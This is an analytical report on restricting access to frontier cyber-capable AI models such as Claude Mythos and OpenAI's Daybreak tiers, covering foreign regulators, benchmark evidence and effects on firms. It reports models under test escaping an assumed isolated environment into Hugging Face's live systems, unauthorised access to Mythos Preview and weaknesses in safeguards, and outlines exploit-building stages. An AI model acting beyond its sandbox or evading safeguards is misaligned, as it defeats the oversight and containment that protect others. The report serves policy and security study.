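# Restricting access to frontier AI models for security reasons, and what developers owe regulators abroad

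## What restricted release is and which authorities are involved

A restricted release supplies an AI model only to recipients that its developer or a government has approved. Developers now use it for some frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time) because those models have become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the best-known case, the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale. Under the name Project Glasswing, it supplied the model to selected organisations to repair their own and open-source software. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, had opened a vetted-access programme two months earlier. The software that these models can attack runs in every country, so regulators, security agencies and financial supervisors outside the United States had to ask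 a private company for access to a model they could not simply buy.

### Why one skill serves both sides

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider crash it, read its data or take control of it. An exploit is a working method of using that mistake. People who hunt for vulnerabilities read the code, guess where it might fail, test the guess and then build an exploit to prove they were right. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, an economic study of Project Glasswing, Mosk (2026) describes how Mythos Preview carries out all these steps from a short instruction, with little human guidance. The same work used to take a skilled researcher weeks.

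Attackers and defenders do the same work until they have a working exploit. Defenders want the exploit too, because without one it is hard to tell whether a suspected flaw is real or how much damage it could do. Then the defender writes a patch and gets users to install it, while the attacker tries to break in before they do. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the example of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed the flaw. An attacker could have used it to crash firewalls that run OpenBSD.

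Developers cannot easily keep a model from learning to hack. Mosk, drawing on Anthropic's researchers, writes that the company did not train Mythos Preview to hack; the ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Developers also cannot easily filter requests by subject, because a request to find the weak point in a piece of code reads the same whoever types it. As Anthropic explained in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models have conservative safeguards that block most cyber work. Such safeguards also hinder people doing legitimate security work. Developers can get around this problem by vetting users, so that they consider who is asking as well as what they ask.

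Anthropic and Mosk use "zero-day" differently, which causes some confusion. In April, Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's developers did not know about. Mosk uses the term only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting when the flaws become publicly known, which is a much smaller and more urgent group.

### The release options

A developer with a new model has roughly five choices, from the most open to the most closed.

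- Open weights: the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone can download them, run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Nobody can call them back.
- General release: anyone in a supported country can use the model through an app or a programming interface, but the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run. The developer can watch for misuse and can switch the model off.
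- General release with safeguards: the same, with filters that block or divert requests on dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a current example, in which a less capable model answers many of the queries that the filters flag.
- Vetted access: only approved recipients can use the model, often with fewer safeguards than the public gets. This is restricted release in the ordinary sense.
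- Internal use only: the developer's own staff use the model and nobody else does. Mythos Preview was in this position until the launch partners began working with it, some weeks before the April announcement.

Structured access means that people use a model through an interface the developer controls and never hold the model itself. Every option listed above except open weights involves some structured access, but the interface can be much more restrictive than a chat window. In August 2026 Anthropic began running Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code. The customer receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested patches, and cannot ask the model for anything else. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when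 a user can steer the model directly, so a user who receives only a patch or an alert presents a much lower risk.

Under differential access, a developer gives defenders a capability before everyone else, or in a stronger form, so that they can fix flaws before attackers have comparable tools. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast, the defenders' head start ends between December 2026 and June 2027, so a restriction that made sense in April 2026 can later lose its justification.

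### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named twelve launch partners, including itself. The other eleven were three cloud and software companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four makers of devices, chips and network equipment (Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Mosk notes that all twelve have their headquarters in the United States. They include some of the largest producers of the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment that other firms depend on. Starting with such firms is useful because one repair at Microsoft or in Linux protects many machines that belong to other people. Anthropic also gave the model to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which it did not name.

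Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. In return, Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned as far as they could. It also promised a public report within 90 days and suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be ideal for running such work in the medium term. In October, Anthropic was still handling admissions itself, with the US government taking part in some of them.

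The June expansion added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. Many came from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, industries that the first group had barely covered. Anthropic said it chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic settled the expansion after working for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, and again published no list of names. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among the recipients, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

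The programme grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools available.

Firms in China and Russia could not join at any stage. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it extended the bar to firms majority-owned by entities in unsupported regions, wherever those firms operate. Mosk lists Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky among the companies that could not obtain the model. This rule is seven months older than Glasswing and covers all of Anthropic's models, including the public ones, so it is little evidence of how dangerous Anthropic judged Mythos to be. No government imposed the rule, although it excludes firms by country much as an export control would.

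### Mythos, Fable and the move to tiers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. It made Claude Fable 5 generally available and gave Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5 as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. A US export order took both offline for part of June. Anthropic released version 5.1 of each in September and version 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two products still share one model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards in the Fable version.

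In most Claude applications, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity queries that Fable 5.2's filters flag, and Claude Opus 5 answers flagged biology queries. The public can already use the restricted model behind filters, so the restriction is only as strong as those filters. An authority asking for "Mythos" is therefore asking Anthropic to remove filters, and it should specify which ones and why.

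By the autumn the circle of Mythos users was no longer small by design. On 6 October Anthropic folded Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted teams reduced safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The new programme has three tiers, and Mythos is available in all of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, sets out the terms:

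- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and the checking of suspected flaws. Individuals can apply, including volunteer maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who earn a fee for each flaw they report. Anthropic checks their identity documents and aims to decide in two days.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing (simulated attacks, with the owner's permission) and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
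- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no target for how long that takes.

Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for that tier, and Anthropic steers most operators to Defense Access. Some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, remain off limits everywhere.

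Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that use of the model requires, by default, 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. This matters to a public body deciding whether to apply, because an agency that scans its own systems with the model would leave a record of that work with a US company for a month. Anthropic is preparing an option that keeps the stored data in the customer's own infrastructure, and some customers already have an exemption.

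### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI adopted a similar system more gradually. It opened a pilot on 5 February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). In August it divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives members OpenAI's general-purpose frontier models for authorised defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and patch testing. Daybreak Red covers more advanced defensive tasks and offensive ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber with the tiers and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, trained it specifically for security tasks. Anthropic, by contrast, uses one model for its restricted and public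 versions. OpenAI has since moved on to a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's November comparison table for Fable 5.2.

Both Daybreak tiers require identity checks, extra account security, continuous monitoring and a legally binding agreement, and since 1 September every account has needed a hardware security key. Figures in it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* suggest that the lower tier may offer little more than the public product, at least for the most sensitive work. On a test of how many restricted security requests each model would answer, the public GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent, the Daybreak Blue version about 2 percent, and the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3 percent.

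Security firms now compete on access to AI models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure, as Axios observed in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI help decide who has that access.

### The authorities

In this report, a foreign authority is any public body outside the developer's home country. These bodies have very different jobs, and what a developer can usefully give each one depends on its job.

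| Body | What it is for | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | Enforcing the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI | Information, and evaluation access where it has to check a developer's account |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Helping Europe defend its networks; it does not enforce the AI Act | Warnings about flaws, and defensive access |
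| AISI, the UK AI Security Institute | Testing frontier models by voluntary agreement with developers | Evaluation access |
| CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing models for the US government | Evaluation access |
| Financial supervisors, such as the Bank of England | Keeping banks and payment systems running | Information for themselves, defensive access for the banks they oversee |

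CAISI is a domestic authority for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other bodies are foreign. Mosk treats CAISI and AISI as the most informative judges of Mythos Preview because both test models independently of the developers. Financial supervisors are concerned with flaws in software that many banks share, although they do not regulate AI models. The Governor of the Bank of England said that Mythos might "crack the whole cyber risk world open."

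Greater legal power has not brought authorities greater access to models. AISI tested Mythos Preview even though it cannot compel developers to hand anything over. The Commission has legal powers under the AI Act, but *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commission had been asking for access for weeks without success. At that point, the Commission and its AI Office had not used their power under the Act to designate models as posing systemic risk.

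### Three requests that people confuse

"Access to Mythos" can mean at least three things, and a developer may have good reason to grant one and refuse another.

A request for information covers what the model can do, how its safeguards work and which systems are exposed. The company can answer with documents and briefings, without giving outsiders access to the model. The sensitive information is the details of unpatched flaws. Anthropic dealt with this in April by publishing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the flaws but will let Anthropic prove later that it had found them.

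Evaluation access lets an authority test the model and its safeguards directly. Testers have to see the model's raw answers and try to get past its filters. They will often also want a version without filters, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a refusal means the model is unable to do the task or a filter blocked the answer. Few people need this access, and they may need it for only a few weeks, but it exposes more of the model than anything else a developer can offer except the weights.

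Defensive access lets an organisation find and fix flaws in its own systems. The results matter more than access to the model itself, so a tool that returns only patches may be enough. There can be many users, and their need is ongoing. Anthropic's three tiers serve this purpose and by default allow "internal use", which Anthropic defines as security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A government team could qualify to test its own networks. A regulator that wants to test whether Mythos's safeguards hold would need a separate agreement, because the definition does not cover that work.

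The European argument of May 2026 mixed up defensive access, evaluation and information. Schaefer reported that banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences, which is a complaint about defensive access. A Cambridge researcher he quoted compared the AI Office's record as a tester with AISI's, which concerns evaluation. The Commission's spokesman pointed to four or five meetings with Anthropic, which could provide information at most. OpenAI's offer to Europe also combined different things, with GPT-5.5-Cyber for the AI Office, businesses and governments, and security briefings from its engineers. An official writing to a developer would do better to specify the request, the system or safeguard it concerns and the people who would use the access, because a refusal can then be judged against a specific request.

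Anyone making or judging a restricted release needs to answer three questions. Is the danger real enough, and the head start useful enough, to justify keeping the model from the public? What does the developer owe authorities abroad, in law and in good practice? Who can settle the matter if the developer and those authorities disagree, or if the developer's own government steps in?

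## Checking whether the security risk justifies a restriction

Withholding a model has costs. Defenders outside the programme go without a useful tool, and authorities abroad have to take a company's word about risks to their own networks. Whether the security benefit outweighs those costs depends on four things, which a developer, a regulator or an outside critic can check separately:

- The lead: can the model do far more than the models anyone can already obtain?
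- The evidence: do the developer's claims survive examination by other people?
- The containment: does the restriction keep out the people it should exclude?
- The time: how long will an unrestricted model take to catch up, and how much can defenders repair before then?

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case, and the answers for it changed a good deal between April and December 2026.

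### The lead over models anyone can obtain

A restricted model needs to be compared with both open-weight models, which a criminal can use without any safeguards, and public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which come with filters. It may be far ahead of open-weight models but only slightly ahead of the best public products. In that case, the realistic alternative to restriction is general release with safeguards.

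AISI tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests one skill in isolation, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

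The network was an easy target because the model started with access to it, there were no active defenders or defensive tools, and actions that would normally set off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

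Ten attempts is also a small sample. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent, so the average number of steps is the better measure for comparing models. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that by May it had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the result that had made Mythos Preview look unique a few weeks earlier.

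ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures something narrower and harder. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw the model gets the vulnerable version of V8, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divide the work into 16 milestones on five levels:

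1. Reach the faulty code.
2. Trigger the fault, for example by crashing the program.
3. Gain some control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that is there to contain such faults.
4. Break out of the sandbox and read or change memory elsewhere in the program.
5. Take over the program and run code of the attacker's choosing.

The grading program tests each exploit rather than relying on the model's own report of success. To check whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, for instance, the program hides a random number there and gives credit only if the exploit returns it. Each model had three tries per flaw, with up to 300 rounds of thinking and acting per try, and Lee and Brumley counted the best result.

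Most public models could reach the flawed code, and the better ones could often trigger the flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 flaws and gained some control inside the sandbox on 12, but never broke out in the standard test. Mythos Preview triggered 37, broke out on 21 and ran its own code on 18. GPT-5.5 was the only one of the eight public models to run its own code, and it did so once, inside OpenAI's own coding tool. The open-weight models were further behind. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not get past triggering the flaw without extra guidance.

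CAISI ran its own version of the test and published scores in July in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its ExploitBench score is the percentage of available milestones that a model reached. CTF Archive is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag exercises.

| Model | Availability | ExploitBench | CTF Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Approved organisations | 57.2 | 65.6 |
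| GPT-5.5 | Public, with safeguards | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Public, with safeguards | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | Open weights | 21.4 | 39.3 |

The ExploitBench percentages understate the lead, because a model earns credit for many milestones before it does anything an attacker could use. The scores were 57% and 41%, but the leading model gained full control on 18 flaws and the other on only one, which is a much larger difference in ability.

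On CTF Archive, though, GPT-5.5 scored five points higher than Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. A third test, which Mosk cites, used 898 real flaws from a wider range of software. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of them and GPT-5.5 for 120. So Mythos Preview's lead was large for attacks on heavily protected software and modest or absent on the other two tests. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so a member of the public using GPT-5.5 would have got less out of it than these scores suggest.

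ExploitBench covers only V8, which it runs without the other defences of a complete browser. Because the model receives the patch, the benchmark measures how well it can attack people who have not yet installed a published fix. It does not test whether the model can find a new flaw.

### The developer's own evidence

Anthropic at first based its case for restriction on its own account of what Mythos Preview had done, and it benefits if people believe it has the most powerful model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that AI companies must fund enormously expensive training, and suggest that some announcements about dangerous models amount to spreading "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt".

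One objection concerns Anthropic's Firefox test, in which the company reported that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 72.4 percent of its attempts. An independent security researcher who read the technical report pointed out that nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already patched. Without those two, the success rate fell below 5 percent. The test also used an imitation of Firefox that lacked some security features, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found the flaws that Mythos Preview exploited.

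This is a fair criticism of the 72.4 percent figure, which readers could take as a measure of how often the model can break into Firefox. It does less to weaken the claim that Mythos Preview is unusually good at building exploits. Lee and Brumley left V8's standard defences on, and the model gained full control on 18 flaws of several kinds, which two easy targets cannot explain. However, Lee and Brumley got the model through a collaboration agreement with Anthropic, and they published full transcripts only for the public models, so outsiders cannot check the Mythos Preview runs as closely.

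Another objection is that other models can also find these flaws. Independent testers gave eight open models code containing one of the flaws from Anthropic's announcement, and all eight identified it, including a very small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The strength of this evidence depends on how much code the testers provided. Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system without being told that there is one. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that existing tools could not have found this particular flaw.

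The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He also objects that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic had a reason to withhold them, which it explained in its May update. The industry's convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. But this explains a delay of only a few months. By November the 90 days had passed for everything Anthropic found in the spring, so a critic could reasonably expect much more of it to be public.

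The best evidence that Mythos Preview can find real flaws comes from Mozilla, which announced two weeks after the launch that it had used the model to find and patch 271 security flaws in Firefox. Mozilla's engineers had to decide whether each problem was worth fixing in their own product, so the number is better evidence than a count of unreviewed reports. In May, employees of the security firm Calif.io announced that they had used Mythos to build an exploit affecting Apple's M5 chips. Neither result shows that another model would have failed, because nobody tested one on the same code under the same conditions.

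Severity ratings are another weak point in the evidence. According to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, Mythos rated about 90 percent of the flaws it found as high severity, while the maintainers of the affected projects put the share closer to 60 percent. A foreign authority that reads "thousands of serious flaws" should discount the number by about a third until the maintainers have reviewed the flaws.

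The critics therefore have a stronger case about finding flaws than about exploiting them. Defenders gain most from a model's ability to find flaws, but the argument for keeping a model from the public depends mainly on whether it can turn flaws into working attacks. AISI, CAISI and Carnegie Mellon all have evidence on that question that did not come from Anthropic.

### Whether the restriction holds

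On 21 April Bloomberg News reported that a few people in a private online group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. The public had first learned of the model in late March, from draft blog posts that Anthropic had left exposed.

A restriction still has value after a breach of this size, because a handful of intruders can do less harm than a general release, and a developer that controls the interface can cut them off. Theft of the weights would be far worse, because the developer could not undo it. But the breach does weaken the claim that only vetted defenders have the model, and it happened when the model had the fewest users. An authority that relies on a restriction should ask the developer how many outsiders got in, how long they had access, what they did with it and how the developer found out.

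Access can also leak through people who have permission. Every organisation in Glasswing has employees and contractors, and attackers can steal their passwords. The restriction also depends on the filters on the public version, and the reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards in June was a failure of such filters.

Restricting who may use a model does nothing about accidents in the developer's own laboratory, even if a government approves every recipient. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed to be isolated, when the models reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who removed safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public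 release and too little to how a model is deployed.

### How much time the restriction buys

In practice, a restriction on one company's model is effective only until someone publishes the weights of a model that is about as good. AISI estimates this lag by matching an open model to the closed model with the most similar test results and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

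AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model 4 to 7 months behind can complete tasks about a third to a half as long as the leader can. The estimate is rough because AISI has few very long tasks to measure with, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above the trend. AISI also warned in July that its lag figure did not show whether open models would repeat the spring's unusually large jump.

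Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, offered an early indication. AISI and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 but well short of the 57.2 percent CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished once in ten attempts.

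Those American models had also improved since April. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top ones now averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 was therefore 44 points behind the newest American models and 25 points behind Mythos Preview. Only the 25-point gap is relevant to whether withholding Mythos Preview still achieved anything.

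UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rested on ExploitBench alone. Even so, the single completed attack was important because a model that anyone would soon be able to download had taken over a weakly defended network from start to finish, and its safeguards had not prevented the attempt. Four public closed models had already done the same. TechInformed later reported that Moonshot had released the weights.

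Defenders have to use their head start to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, report it privately, write a patch and persuade users to install it. Under the 90-day disclosure convention, a flaw that Mythos Preview found on 7 April would become public in early July. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, a comparable open model would appear between early August and early November. That would leave users one to four months to install the patch, assuming the maintainer met the deadline.

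Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had no known patch by 22 May. Its public count for that date, recorded by the open-source security project Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, and Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of them. The security firm VulnCheck noted that the 1,596 came from 23,019 candidates. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the others, and most were still waiting for a person to check them.

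Maintainers were also short of time. According to passages from Anthropic's May update quoted by longform.social, they were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Large companies coped better. Mosk found that the firms with access fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

In September, five months into the programme, VulnCheck found that maintainers had received 9.8 percent of Anthropic's findings and fixed 0.8 percent, or 202 flaws. The record also listed 245 findings as withdrawn. Repairs then sped up. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, an increase of more than 400 patches in about two months, compared with about 100 over the whole summer. But Anthropic reported some 2,500 flaws in the same two months, roughly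 six for every patch, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew to about 4,450, including any that maintainers had rejected. At the autumn's pace, clearing them would take nearly two years even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

These figures exclude the code that Glasswing's members repaired in their own products, and they may miss flaws that maintainers fixed without telling anyone. They do show that there are too few people to check and repair flaws. Restricting a model for another month helps open-source software only to the extent that maintainers can use the time to do that work. A developer that wants to justify a longer restriction could pay for more maintainers.

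Two earlier findings make the situation worse. If small open models can already recognise some of these flaws, attackers do not need to wait for a model as good as Mythos Preview. ExploitBench also shows that a published patch can help an attacker. Mythos Preview turned the patch for one V8 flaw into a full exploit in all three attempts, at a typical cost of $43. Once open models can do this routinely, organisations that install updates slowly will be in danger soon after each fix appears.

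### The four checks in April 2026

On 7 April, officials outside the United States had little evidence beyond Anthropic's announcement. A week earlier, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reported that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company from start to finish. AISI's tests then showed that Mythos Preview could do so on a broadly similar network. Mythos Preview's lead over public models was real, and it was largest over open-weight models, which criminals could use without supervision.

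Anthropic's own evidence was mixed. The Firefox percentage raised expectations too high and most of the flaws were still secret, but AISI's results supported the central claim without relying on Anthropic's figures. There was a gap in the containment from the first day, and the public did not learn about it for two weeks. The lag that AISI measured in 2025 implied that open-weight models would catch up between October 2026 and February 2027. This left enough time for several large software companies to search for and patch flaws in products that billions of people use.

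On this evidence, a temporary restriction was reasonable, but the case for it soon weakened. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which could finish the same simulated attack, to the public. Anthropic then had to show that withholding Mythos Preview altogether was better than releasing it with strong filters. In June it released Fable 5 with filters, which suggests that it had come to prefer that approach.

### The same checks in December 2026

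Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and published the weights in November. It had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability first (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). AISI's tests soon showed that the released model was still good at hacking.

On 8 December AISI announced that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach this level. On the "Doing Life" network, it completed the attack in 3 of 10 tries and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten tries each are too few to show which model is better,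 but these results give little reason to think Mythos 5 is still well ahead.

The new networks also partly address the earlier criticism that test targets were undefended. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every machine on Doing Life ran real-time antivirus software and that the network had weaker login methods switched off. Faisal put the cost of a successful run at about $42. AISI had to disable safeguards on Mythos 5 for the comparison, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as released and refused nothing. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

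Closed models have since moved further ahead. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat the hardest network AISI had built.

The security case for restricting a model of Mythos Preview's ability has mostly gone. Anybody with enough computing power can run an open model that matches its successor on AISI's networks, and Anthropic's rules cannot affect that. Defenders' head start ended about seven months after the April launch, at the far end of AISI's estimate and earlier than Anthropic had forecast in June, with thousands of reported flaws still unpatched. Withholding such a model from a hospital, a foreign bank or a national cybersecurity agency now mainly hinders defenders.

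Claude Mythos 5.2, the version that Anthropic restricts today, has to be assessed separately, because AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with June's Mythos 5 and pointed out that Anthropic has more capable models. If version 5.2 is as far ahead of open weights as Mythos Preview was in April, the case for vetting its users is as strong as it was then. Independent testers would have to measure that lead, and Anthropic should not expect foreign authorities to infer it from results for an older model. Individuals can now apply for Mythos, and Fable 5.2 is on general sale, so the restriction now depends far more on filters and account vetting than on a short list of trusted companies.

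A developer that restricts a new model can set a review date from the start. Four months after launch, the short end of AISI's estimate, is sensible, with an earlier review if an open-weight model comes close on the tests that justified the restriction. At the review, the developer should publish the model's current lead and the number of flaws still unrepaired. An authority that has to accept the restriction can ask in advance for the review date and these figures.

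## Measuring the effects on firms with and without access

AISI and Carnegie Mellon tested Mythos Preview's abilities in a laboratory. A regulator also needs to know whether access makes real software safer, and how far firms without it fall behind. The most detailed evidence is Mosk's November 2026 study of Project Glasswing. He found that firms with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws as they otherwise would have, and repaired them no more slowly. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. His main comparison is with Chinese firms, so the results are weak evidence of how exclusion affects European firms.

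### The comparison

Most security flaws that become public get a number on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, an international register that shows the affected product, the publication date and often the finder. Mosk counted the flaws disclosed in each firm's products each month from October 2025 to September 2026, six months either side of the launch. Thirteen firms had access, twelve as launch partners and IBM from May. He compared them with 267 Chinese firms, which could not use any Anthropic model in that period.

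A before-and-after count for the thirteen firms alone would mislead, because disclosures were rising elsewhere too. Mosk used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the growth in the group with access and removes the growth in the group without it. What remains is the effect of access, provided that both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. His averages allow a simple version of the calculation:

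| Flaws disclosed per firm and month | Before launch | After launch | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Glasswing firms | 29.2 | 115.5 | 3.96 times |
| 267 Chinese firms | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.23 times |

After the launch, each Glasswing firm would have disclosed 35.8 flaws per month if its disclosures had grown at the Chinese firms' rate. The actual figure was 3.2 times as high.

Two very large firms account for much of that. Microsoft's disclosures rose from about 100 a month before the launch to 592 a month between June and September, and Google's from 70 to 671, while the Linux Foundation's barely changed. Mosk therefore based his main estimate on the logarithm of each firm's count, which gives every firm's proportional growth the same weight. The estimate was 0.784, meaning that members' disclosures grew 2.2 times as much as those at the Chinese firms (e to the power 0.784). This comes to about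 36 extra disclosures a month for an average member, which is a better guide to what a typical member gained than the higher figure.

The estimate held up well in Mosk's tests. Leaving out any one member changed it little, and Mosk found no effect when using a false launch date one year earlier. The two groups had also grown at similar rates in the months before the partners got early access, as the method requires.

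### Whether Chinese firms are a fair comparison

Anthropic picked large firms with widely used products, and such firms might have gained more from any new AI tool. The Chinese firms are much smaller. Five of them, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. When Mosk kept only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, the effect fell from about 120 to about 90 percent.

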